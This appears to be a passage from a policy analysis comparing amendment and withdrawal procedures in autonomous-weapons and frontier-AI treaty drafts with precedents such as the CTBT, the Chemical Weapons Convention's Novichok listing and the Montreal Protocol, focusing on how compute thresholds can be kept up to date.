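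Amendments to a CCW protocol would be harder to adopt but easier to bring into force. With 100 parties, a single objection would block adoption, but an adopted amendment would need only 20 acceptances to enter into force, compared with 51 under any of the other three clauses. For a treaty on a fast-moving technology, the stand-alone clauses still look better. Slow ratification does less harm than a veto, because the willing states already have an agreed text that they can start applying voluntarily.

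The main objection to a stand-alone treaty is that important states might not join it. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against moving them outside the CCW. Liu adds that supporters who leave the CCW risk losing governments that would back an instrument only within it. An easy amendment clause does not solve this problem and may make it slightly worse, because a military power that joined later would have one vote among many and no veto over the text. That gives such powers another reason to prefer the CCW.

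### Which words would wear out first?

Drafters have paid much more attention to the content of the rules than to how states would change them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from December, contains no amendment clause. Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did not ask for one in the proposals they published in August 2026 either. A draft CCW protocol can do without a clause because Article 8 of the CCW covers amendments to every protocol, but a stand-alone treaty without one would be subject to the default rules of treaty law.

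The characterisation of a LAWS is the part that technology is most likely to make outdated. The draft that Just Security described in late August characterised such a system as one or more weapons combined with technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human" at the controls. The group changed this text before adopting its report. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of the new version on 4 September.

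The chair singled out the expression "specific group of targets", which is probably the weakest point. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that is given only a class of targets and selects which objects to attack within that class remains a LAWS. This distinction works when an officer picks the formation, but militaries also use AI to propose targets. If software lists 30 vehicles and an officer approves the list in a minute, it is hard to say whether the officer or the software determined the group. A state could present almost any weapon as one with human-chosen targets, and officers would contribute less as the software improved.

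The words "is capable of" would cause a different problem, because a software update can give an existing drone new abilities overnight. The chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This prevents a developer from escaping the rules by calling full autonomy a secondary function. But if most armed drones eventually have an autonomous mode, the characterisation will cover most armed drones, including those that soldiers always steer by hand. Parties might then want to narrow it, and states that want exemptions could use an amendment procedure that was designed for tightening the rules.

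"Intervention by a human" could also become harder to apply as one person supervises more weapons. Someone who can stop a swarm of 500 drones but cannot follow what each one is doing intervenes in a much more limited sense than the pilot of a single aircraft. The December draft would also have had states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Naming one technique does not narrow the rule, because "including" makes it an example. A rule limited to that technique would have missed a system that retrained itself between missions.

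The group argued at length over the word "lethal", but technical change is less likely to affect it. The December draft already made clear that a weapon can count as a LAWS even if it is used only to injure people or destroy objects. Stop Killer Robots would still drop the word from a treaty because it considers lethality an effect of a weapon, not one of its characteristics.

Rules about a weapon's targets may last longer than rules about its technology. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning systems that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It also proposed limiting the remaining systems to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Neither proposal depends on how the software works, so a new kind of AI would not by itself make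 either obsolete. The difficulty is political, since the group's draft lacked these limits and the ICRC was asking to add them.

Parties could settle some of these questions by agreeing on an interpretation. The chair's statement on 4 September was an early attempt, and Colombia wanted future work to build on it as well as on the report. But a chair's reading is not an agreement among the parties. Türkiye recorded its own understandings at the same meeting, including that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. If negotiators want such explanations to reduce the need for later amendments, all the parties should adopt the explanations along with the treaty.

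The December draft also had a more open-ended safeguard, which described the characterisation as without prejudice to its "potential modification" and to the possible exclusion of some types of system. That wording is reasonable in a working document, but in a treaty it would allow for changes without settling who could make them or by what vote. Under the CCW, Article 8 would presumably govern such changes, giving every party to the protocol a veto over both a wider definition and a new exemption.

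### The two-tier approach

Many states want an instrument with a "two-tier approach", which Switzerland described to the expert group as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others. The bans in the December draft covered systems that are indiscriminate by nature and uses whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other systems, the draft listed measures such as limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own. It also called for testing and operator training.

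The two-tier approach sorts weapons into two groups. It is unrelated to a two-tier regime, in which some parties have accepted an amendment and others remain under the original text. A treaty could have either or both.

States disagree about how much of the approach remains in the September report. Spain said the report followed it, and France found both prohibitions and regulations in the text. Cuba regretted that the approach was missing and that the group had deleted prohibitions. A future protocol could therefore start with weak bans that its supporters hope to strengthen later.

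Under this approach, parties may also want to move a weapon from the regulated group to the prohibited one after seeing it in use, a kind of amendment that a simple ban does not need. Under Article 8, both that change and an update to a testing requirement need consensus among the protocol's parties and 20 acceptances. Drafters who want testing rules to keep up with the technology, without making the bans equally easy to loosen, would have to write separate procedures for the testing rules and the bans.

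## What do draft treaties on frontier AI say about their own amendment?

People drafting treaties on frontier AI have thought more about amendment than the governments negotiating over autonomous weapons have, but the drafters disagree about who should control it.

The oldest draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has no amendment article. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with current methods would cause human extinction. *Article XIV* of the draft treaty on the book's website gives every party a veto over amendments. In November 2025 a MIRI team reworked much of that text into *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis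 and colleagues, 2025), which leaves amendment to the United States and China. The table also includes the Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI and human rights, the only one of the four texts that states have adopted.

| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose an amendment | No rule | Any party | The Executive Council (others may only recommend) | Any party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties |
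| Support needed to consider it | No rule | One-third of parties | None beyond the Council | None |
| Who must agree | No rule | All parties, though silence may count as agreement | All Council members, at first the US and China | The Committee of Ministers, then all parties |
| When it takes effect | No rule | On acceptance by all, or 90 days after a Council recommendation if no party rejects it | As soon as the Council agrees | On the 30th day after all parties have accepted |
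| Whom it binds | Parties that accept it, by default | All parties | All parties | All parties |
| Review meetings | At least yearly | Every three years | Every three years | When necessary, or when a majority of parties asks |
| Notice for withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months, plus surrender of chips | 12 months, plus surrender of chips | 3 to 4 months |
| Closest family | Soft Majority, by default | Hard Veto | Hard Majority | Hard Veto |

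### A draft without an amendment clause

Miotti's draft would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute. Systems above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would need safeguards. Miotti expected better algorithms to make both figures too lenient over time. The parties would therefore meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and a new international agency would eventually adjust both thresholds.

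But the draft only requires the parties to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency, and it gives the annual meeting no voting rule. Until the agency existed, the parties could agree that the word "initially" already lets them set a new cap, but all of them would probably have to agree. Otherwise they would have to amend the treaty under the default rules of treaty law, which could leave some states under the old cap and others under a stricter one. This might be manageable at the start, since the treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, but much less so with 100 parties.

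Miotti's draft treaty has no amendment article. Miotti borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both have one, but gives no reason for leaving it out. Without an amendment article, the default rules would apply, and these come closest to a Soft Majority.

### Does silence count as consent?

The book treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. *Article III*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, reserves seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and has a conference of all the parties elect the other ten members for two-year terms. No member would have a veto. The Council would have to try for consensus, but if it had not reached one after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting could decide.

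Any party may propose an amendment to the main text, but the parties formally consider it only if one-third of them support that. With 190 parties, that threshold would be 64 states, so the United States and China could not get an amendment considered by themselves.

The next two paragraphs of Article XIV are hard to reconcile. Under paragraph 4, amendments "are not ratified until accepted by all State Parties (with no negative votes)". Under paragraph 5, a proposal that the Council recommends to all the parties counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Suppose the Council recommends an amendment, 150 of the 190 parties accept it, and the other 40 do nothing. After 90 days, the amendment is approved under paragraph 5 but still needs 40 acceptances under paragraph 4.

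The conflict disappears if silence is one way of accepting an amendment. The words "with no negative votes" support this reading, since they suggest that an amendment passes if no one objects. Reading paragraph 5 as covering only technical changes would leave it with almost no use, because the agency can already change definitions and implementation methods by a majority vote of the Council, and the conference of the parties revises the annexes. "Approved" may also refer to the adoption of the text and "ratified" to each state's later consent. The 90-day rule would then speed up only adoption, and one parliament that never votes could still block the amendment.

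The wording resembles Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also requires one-third support to consider an amendment and has a 90-day no-objection rule. There, though, the 90-day rule applies only to administrative and technical changes, while amendments go to a conference and then need ratification. The book treaty appears to have merged the two procedures, which would explain the confusion.

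Both paragraphs make the most sense if silence counts as acceptance. The procedure is still a Hard Veto, because any party can block an amendment, but a party has to object to do so. If each of 190 parties independently objects with probability 0.001, the amendment passes about 83% of the time, compared with about 15% in the earlier example of 190 formal ratifications.

Much of this advantage would disappear if governments objected as a precaution. A government that needs its parliament's approval for new treaty obligations might have to reject an amendment just because parliament could not vote within 90 days. The Council could also start the process with little support, because its quorum is ten members and six votes could be enough to recommend an amendment. Drafters could fix most of this by stating in paragraph 4 that silence counts as acceptance after a Council recommendation, specifying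 when the 90 days begin, and letting a state ask for more time without rejecting the change.

### Amendment by two governments

Scher and colleagues kept much of the book treaty's wording but rewrote its governance. Their Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and can act only by consensus. It oversees a technical body that proposes changes to definitions and limits, and each Council member can veto that body's decisions.

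The Council circulates a proposed amendment to all the parties, along with its reasons and the effects it expects. The amendment takes effect once the Council members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The draft sets no minimum time between circulating an amendment and bringing it into force, so the two governments could do both on the same day.

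In the book treaty, every party can veto changes to the main text, but no party, not even the United States or China, can veto a technical change that the Council passes by majority. In the MIRI paper, the United States and China can each veto both kinds of change, and the other parties can veto neither.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement mainly on political grounds. They argue that the United States and China will have an outsized say in any case, because they lead AI development and no agreement would work without both. They also argue that an agreement is most responsive when few parties have to approve a change. If each government has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, two will both agree 81% of the time, but five will all agree only 59% of the time. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may negotiate seats on the Council, and each new seat would add another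 veto.

They also argue that requiring consensus makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to weaken it. This works if only one of the two governments wants to relax the limits. If both do, Article XIV does not stop them, and these two governments may well have the most to gain from building stronger models. Even the ban on developing superintelligence can be amended under Article XIV.

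The Council may revise the agreement only "as necessary to ensure its purposes are achieved", so another party could argue that repealing the ban exceeds this power. But under the draft's dispute procedure, the Council rules on complaints, so the United States and China would be judging their own decision.

The precedents in the paper do not support giving two states this much control. The paper models the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board cannot amend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its other examples, including the Outer Space Treaty, mostly involve states that used review conferences or negotiated new treaties because the existing treaty was hard to amend. The commentary also describes major revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", which is true of the book's treaty but not of the paper's clause, so the phrase may be left over from an earlier draft.

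The paper's procedure is a Hard Veto while the United States and China are the only parties. Once other states join, it is closer to a Hard Majority, because those states can neither block an amendment nor opt out of it. It still differs from an ordinary Hard Majority clause, which would require most of the parties to agree. Even the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which gives three named states a veto, requires a majority of all the parties.

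The rule does not seem to have changed since. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the same procedure, but the Council would now "initially and perhaps ultimately" consist of the United States and China. This is slightly less open to expansion than the 2025 text, which included the possibility of other states with significant power or leverage over AI development joining. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version in a conference's proceedings with the same title and essentially the same abstract. That version is 16 pages long, while the 2025 report has more than 50 pages including appendices and remains the fullest source for the clause.

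### Leaving after an unwanted amendment

Suppose South Korea joins the agreement in the MIRI paper without a seat on the Council. Like every other party, it would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to move its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them. The rule covers clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

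Two years later, the United States and China decide to extend the limits on training new models to running existing ones, which the draft largely permits. South Korea learns of the amendment when the Council circulates it. It can recommend changes, and the Council may invite it to join the debate, but it has no vote. When the two governments agree, the amendment also binds South Korea, because South Korea gave up the default protection of Article 40(4) of the Vienna Convention when it ratified the agreement.

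South Korea could then withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It would have to give 12 months' notice, and the amendment would bind it throughout. During that year, it would also have to either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of the country, under control that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. This could mean giving up much of a major industry, which includes Samsung and SK Hynix. The draft does not provide for compensation.

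The agreement would still affect South Korea after it withdrew. The parties would deny it AI chips, as they would any other outsider. If they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence, they could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range up to cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that never joined would face the same restrictions and threats, but it would have kept its existing chips and factories. This gives a technologically advanced country a good reason to stay out or to insist on a Council seat.

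The same withdrawal terms formally apply to the United States and China, but those two could probably avoid them much more easily. The Council must approve the arrangements for a departing state's chips by consensus, and nothing in the draft excludes a departing Council member from that decision.

Scher and colleagues want withdrawal to be difficult because a state that leaves to build superintelligence could endanger everyone and lead others to follow. Removing its chips before it leaves would make the remaining parties less likely to see a need to attack it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty one year, and neither makes a departing state give up its equipment.

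The book treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, has nearly the same withdrawal terms in *Article XV*, but it would give each state a veto over every amendment to the main text. Under most Hard Majority treaties, a state can be outvoted but can leave. The MIRI paper gives ordinary parties neither protection.

Other proposals would make withdrawal much easier. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice for a treaty that caps training compute. If a state outside the treaty obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and began building a data centre, the parties should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that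 Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed.

Scher and colleagues treat withdrawal mostly as a danger to the remaining parties, while Finke treats it as a way to make joining acceptable, since governments' views of AI risk are likely to change faster than their views on most subjects. Finke also warns that a state is more likely to violate a treaty if it has given up too much sovereignty, particularly if the other parties have no technical means to switch off its data centres.

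If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, there is a reasonable case for their withdrawal terms. Combining those terms with an amendment procedure that gives most parties no vote is harder to defend. A state might accept a severe penalty for leaving an agreement whose obligations it knew in advance, but under this draft two other governments could add obligations after it joined. Drafters could keep the withdrawal terms and limit this risk, for example by requiring a majority of the other parties to approve any amendment that gives them new obligations.

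### The treaty that states have adopted

The Council of Europe's convention has a conventional and very strict amendment rule. Under Article 28 of the final text, any party, the Committee of Ministers (in which the organisation's member states sit) or the Conference of the Parties may propose an amendment. The Conference gives an opinion on proposals from a party or the Committee. If the Committee then approves the text, the amendment enters into force on the 30th day after all the parties have reported their acceptance.

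This is a Hard Veto with an extra stage. Six of the 21 signatories are not members of the Council of Europe: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the European Union. If they became parties, they would have no vote in the Committee, but each could block an amendment by not accepting it. Article 28 sets no date for counting "all Parties", so a state that joined while an amendment was waiting for acceptances would presumably have to accept it too.

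The convention itself is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. Only the European Union has ratified it so far, and its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if the other four came in December, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

The difficulty of amending the convention once it is in force may not matter much. It has no compute threshold or other technical limit that could quickly become outdated. It requires each party to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and to consider for itself whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. Article 22 lets any party give people more protection than the convention requires, so a government can adopt stricter rules without waiting for an amendment. The Conference of the Parties can also recommend how to interpret the text.

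A party to the Council of Europe convention can withdraw without giving a reason, and its withdrawal takes effect after three to four months. These terms suit a treaty about how governments protect people from harmful uses of AI, because a party can keep its own protections whatever other countries do. They suit a treaty that sets a compute threshold less well, because a government that lowers its own limit may let another country's developers take the lead.

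## Can technical limits be updated without a full amendment?

Governments have changed lists, dates and figures in treaties on chemical weapons, ozone and shipping through simplified procedures that don't require ratification. A compute threshold is harder to handle this way because it goes out of date much faster than a list of chemicals, and because changing it can change what the treaty bans.

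### The test-ban procedure, step by step

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, sets out its simplified procedure in unusual detail. According to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, the procedure covers only administrative or technical changes to certain parts of the treaty's protocol, including the list of monitoring stations and the parameters for screening the events they detect. Changes to the rules on on-site inspections need a formal amendment.

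1. A party sends its proposal to the director-general of the treaty's organisation, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The evaluation does not approve or reject anything.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of parties, checks that the change really is technical. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, it recommends that the parties adopt or reject it.
3. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands.
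4. If even one party objects, the Conference of all the parties decides at its next session. It tries for consensus first, but after a 24-hour delay two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. The Conference also settles any dispute about whether the change is technical.
5. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the director-general announces it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

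An objection therefore only moves the decision to the Conference, where the objector can be outvoted and still be bound, as under a Hard Majority clause. If nobody objected and each body used its full time, a change would take about a year (90 + 90 + 180 days). An objection would add the wait for the next Conference.

No party has used this procedure. The CTBT opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. It needs ratification by all 44 states on a fixed list, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

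### How Novichok agents joined the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a nearly identical procedure in Article XV, and its 193 parties have used it. The Convention's Annex on Chemicals has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic known warfare agents and their key ingredients. Parties must declare the facilities that handle these chemicals and admit inspectors. The schedules stayed the same from 1997, when the Convention entered into force, until 2020.

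In March 2018, former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-era nerve agents that did not appear on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the response at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention. In early April, Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules, and Russia soon asked the OPCW's secretariat to draft a change. But only a party to the Convention can formally propose one, and none did for another six months.

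- On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a joint proposal. Russia submitted a rival package of five elements on 30 November.
- On 14 January 2019 the Executive Council backed the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.
- On 25 February the Council voted to reject Russia's package, largely because the secretariat had found that one of the five elements did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.
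- On 9 April, shortly before the 90 days ran out, Russia lodged an objection to the joint proposal, and Burundi challenged the Council's decision against Russia's package. Both proposals went to the Conference.
- On 27 November the Conference adopted the joint proposal and a modified version of Russia's, by consensus and with a single stroke of the gavel.

The director-general notified the parties on 10 December, and the changes took effect for all of them on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). The process took just under 20 months from the first proposal to entry into force. Without objections, the joint proposal could have taken effect about eight months earlier, in October 2019.

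That delay was probably worthwhile. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position once other states had accepted its alternative proposal. Although Britain had blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, Russia still joined a consensus to list the type of agent used there. The two-thirds rule may have helped, since Russia knew it could lose a vote.

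According to CBW Events' report on the conference, no state had to send the treaty's depositary a formal acceptance. Governments did have to check whether their own laws covered the new chemicals. Some also had until October 2020 to declare facilities already working with them, so the change took effect in practice later than it did in law.

The change also showed how easily a list can omit a dangerous chemical. It added five families of compounds to Schedule 1, according to Chemistry World. Two months later, in August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that still wasn't on any schedule, even though its structure combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals.

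The longer delay came before the procedure began. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011 but could not verify the claims about them in the open literature, and no government proposed listing them until after the 2018 Salisbury attack. A simplified procedure is therefore of little use unless someone is monitoring for developments that would justify an update.

### Ozone and shipping

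The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for cutting the production and use of substances it already covers. The parties try for consensus, but two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt an adjustment if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds all parties six months after they receive notice.

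The original protocol only required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties adjusted the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Adding a new substance to the protocol requires an amendment, which states have to ratify. The London meeting produced both kinds of change. The adjustments took effect for all parties in March 1991, while the amendment entered into force in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it.

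Shipping conventions rely on tacit acceptance. The main example is the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which sets rules for things like fire protection and lifeboats. Governments in a committee can adopt changes to most of its technical rules by a two-thirds majority of those voting. They then set a deadline for objections, normally two years and never less than one. The change counts as accepted at the deadline unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

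Governments introduced this rule because the 1960 version of the convention had required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. By 2023 they had amended the 1974 version 58 times. One set of amendments, a security code for ships and ports that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, entered into force less than 19 months after it was adopted.

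The Montreal rule looks like the better model for a compute threshold. Tacit acceptance lets an objecting state keep the old rule, which is tolerable in shipping because a ship that does not meet the common standard may have trouble in foreign ports. With a compute threshold, the objector would most likely be a state that wants to train larger models, and an exemption would allow it to do so. The tonnage rule is still useful as a model for weighting objections, which an AI treaty could do by each state's share of computing power. But one or two countries might then have a large enough share to block any change.

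### What would a limit of 10^24 FLOP be worth?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a much quicker procedure for changing its thresholds. Its main limit, the Strict Threshold, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's technical body can change this figure unless the United States or China vetoes the change on the Executive Council. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can change the threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. The treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives its director-general the same power, but a majority vote of its Council is enough to keep the change.

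Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit after *t* years would match a run of 3^*t* × 10^24 FLOP at the original efficiency. After 20 months, the time the Novichok change took, that is about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft mentions two 2025 models just above the limit, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Within 20 months, developers could legally train models at least as capable as both.

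A formal amendment can take far longer. A 2005 amendment to a convention on protecting nuclear material took nearly 11 years to enter into force. The table shows how many times more effective a training run at an unchanged limit would be after each delay.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 12 months (an unopposed change in the CTBT) | After 20 months (the Novichok change) | After 11 years (a slow amendment) |
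|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.0 | 86 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 4.6 | 24,000 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 6.2 | 177,000 |
| 7.5-fold | 7.5 | 29 | 4.2 billion |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) is the source for all the rates except the threefold figure. It combines four estimates into a central figure of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. This is only a rough guide here, because the main estimate concerns the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, while a treaty threshold limits the compute used to train it.

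Other sources do not narrow the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold gain per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a median of about tenfold by comparing individual models of similar capability. However, its comparisons ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

The figures for 11 years are the least certain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the total gain over about ten years at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs of 10^16 FLOP it may have been only 20-fold. At the scale of 2023 models, a single design change, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer used in today's language models, accounted for 72 percent of the measured progress on a logarithmic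 scale. A procedure tied to an annual meeting could miss a jump like that, which is a good argument for an emergency power.

Past averages may also be too low for the next few years. OpenAI's figures show its models improving much faster in 2026 at predicting text, the task developers first train them on. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to AI doing more of the work, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a staff member of the AI evaluator METR, speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research.

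None of these rates accounts for the treaty's own effect on progress. Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient. If the restrictions worked, progress could slow to the lowest rate in the table or below it. The technical body would test models trained within the limits to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. These tests would give it a routine way to notice that a threshold was out of date, which the OPCW lacked for Novichoks.

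The research restrictions matter because lowering the threshold works only for a limited time. To offset threefold annual progress, the technical body would have to divide the limit by three every year, and the limit would reach 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, can complete a run of that size in about a week, so the body would then have to monitor smaller clusters as well. After 11 years, an equivalent limit would ban a run that a single H100 could finish in under two hours. Nobody could realistically enforce such a limit, however quickly the parties could update it.

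### A measure that ages more slowly

Drafters could also limit a measure closer to what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* links the logarithm of this score to the abilities of past models: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for models with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. More efficient training would bring a model to that limit sooner, so the limit would not need constant tightening.

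Perplexity has its own problems as a treaty limit. Mowshowitz points out that scores depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into units, which makes different companies' models hard to compare. Perplexity also covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, because most of the improvement came from later stages. A developer also learns a model's perplexity only once training is under way, whereas it can calculate the compute for a run in advance. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities directly, but they settled on compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

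### When the number is the ban

A mistake in the chemical schedules does limited damage, because the schedules do not define what the Chemical Weapons Convention bans. Under the Convention's "general-purpose criterion", any toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a suitable amount. Poisoning someone with a Novichok was therefore illegal long before Novichoks were added to the schedules in 2020. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, so taking a chemical off Schedule 1 would weaken inspections but would not make it a legal weapon.

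A compute threshold determines much more of what a treaty bans in practice. Article I of Scher and colleagues' draft bans the development of superintelligence, but nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it. Article II therefore presumes that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence, as does the corresponding article of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website. If the technical body raised the threshold from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, the wording of Article I would stay the same, but inspectors could approve a run of 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs had only recently passed 10^26 FLOP when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out.

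Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their draft lets the technical body change "specific definitions and implementation methods", while "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles need an amendment. It is unclear whether a thousandfold increase in the threshold would need one. The threshold is a definition, and Article IV expressly allows the body to modify it, but an increase that large would defeat the purpose of having a limit. The number's placement in the main text adds to the confusion, because any revision there would normally count as an amendment, so an annex would be a better place for it.

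In this draft, classifying a change as technical rather than as an amendment hardly affects who controls it, because the United States and China can block either kind. The other parties would mainly lose notice, since the Council has to circulate proposed amendments with its reasons but doesn't have to do this for technical changes. The classification matters much more in the book's treaty, where as few as six Council members could approve a higher threshold as a technical change. A government that joined relying on its veto over amendments might be unable to block a change to the threshold, the most important number in the treaty.

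The objection also applies to tightening the limits. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would ban much ordinary machine learning that no government meant to prohibit when it signed. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that overzealous officials could impose restrictions with little or no benefit.

### Who decides what counts as technical?

Under the CTBT, the Conference decides whether a disputed change is technical by the same two-thirds rule it uses to adopt the change. A two-thirds majority that wants a change can therefore also rule that it qualifies for the easier procedure. This is less worrying when the procedure covers monitoring stations, because changing the stations cannot legalise a nuclear explosion. The same rule would be a weak safeguard for a compute threshold.

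The Chemical Weapons Convention largely specifies which provisions can be changed without a full amendment. Under Article XV, all changes to the Annex on Chemicals go through the simplified procedure, even if someone considers them political, but certain provisions on confidentiality and short-notice inspections cannot be changed that way. The Montreal Protocol lets parties make deeper cuts to a listed substance without a full amendment, but requires one to add a new substance. Both rules are easier to apply than a test of whether a change is "technical".

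An AI treaty could let the technical body set the threshold anywhere between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and require an amendment for anything outside that range. The ceiling would stop the body from weakening the ban, while the floor would keep it from restricting universities and small companies. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a body that started at the ceiling and tried to hold capabilities constant would reach the floor after about four years. All the parties could sensibly reconsider the limit then, because lowering it further would mean monitoring computers that they had agreed to leave alone.

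### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, tightening a limit permanently is no easier than relaxing it, because either government on the Council can veto either change. This favours looser limits, because if the two governments disagree and the threshold stays where it is, threefold progress makes it three times weaker within a year.

A related flaw is that the draft does not restrict the emergency power to tightening limits. A director-general could raise the threshold for 30 days on the grounds that a country outside the treaty was pulling ahead. At the training speed the draft assumes, 10,000 H100 chips could complete a run of about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, roughly 26 times the normal limit. The model would still exist after the old threshold returned. A mistaken 30-day tightening, by contrast, would only delay some training runs. Drafters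 could fix this by allowing emergency changes only when they tighten limits.

The parties could also write regular reductions into the treaty, so that the threshold fell every year unless they voted to stop it. Deadlock would then no longer weaken the limit. But the right rate is hard to choose. If the threshold fell threefold a year, after five years it would be 32 times too strict if efficiency had grown only 1.5-fold a year, and almost 100 times too lax if efficiency had grown 7.5-fold a year. A technical body would still need to correct the schedule.

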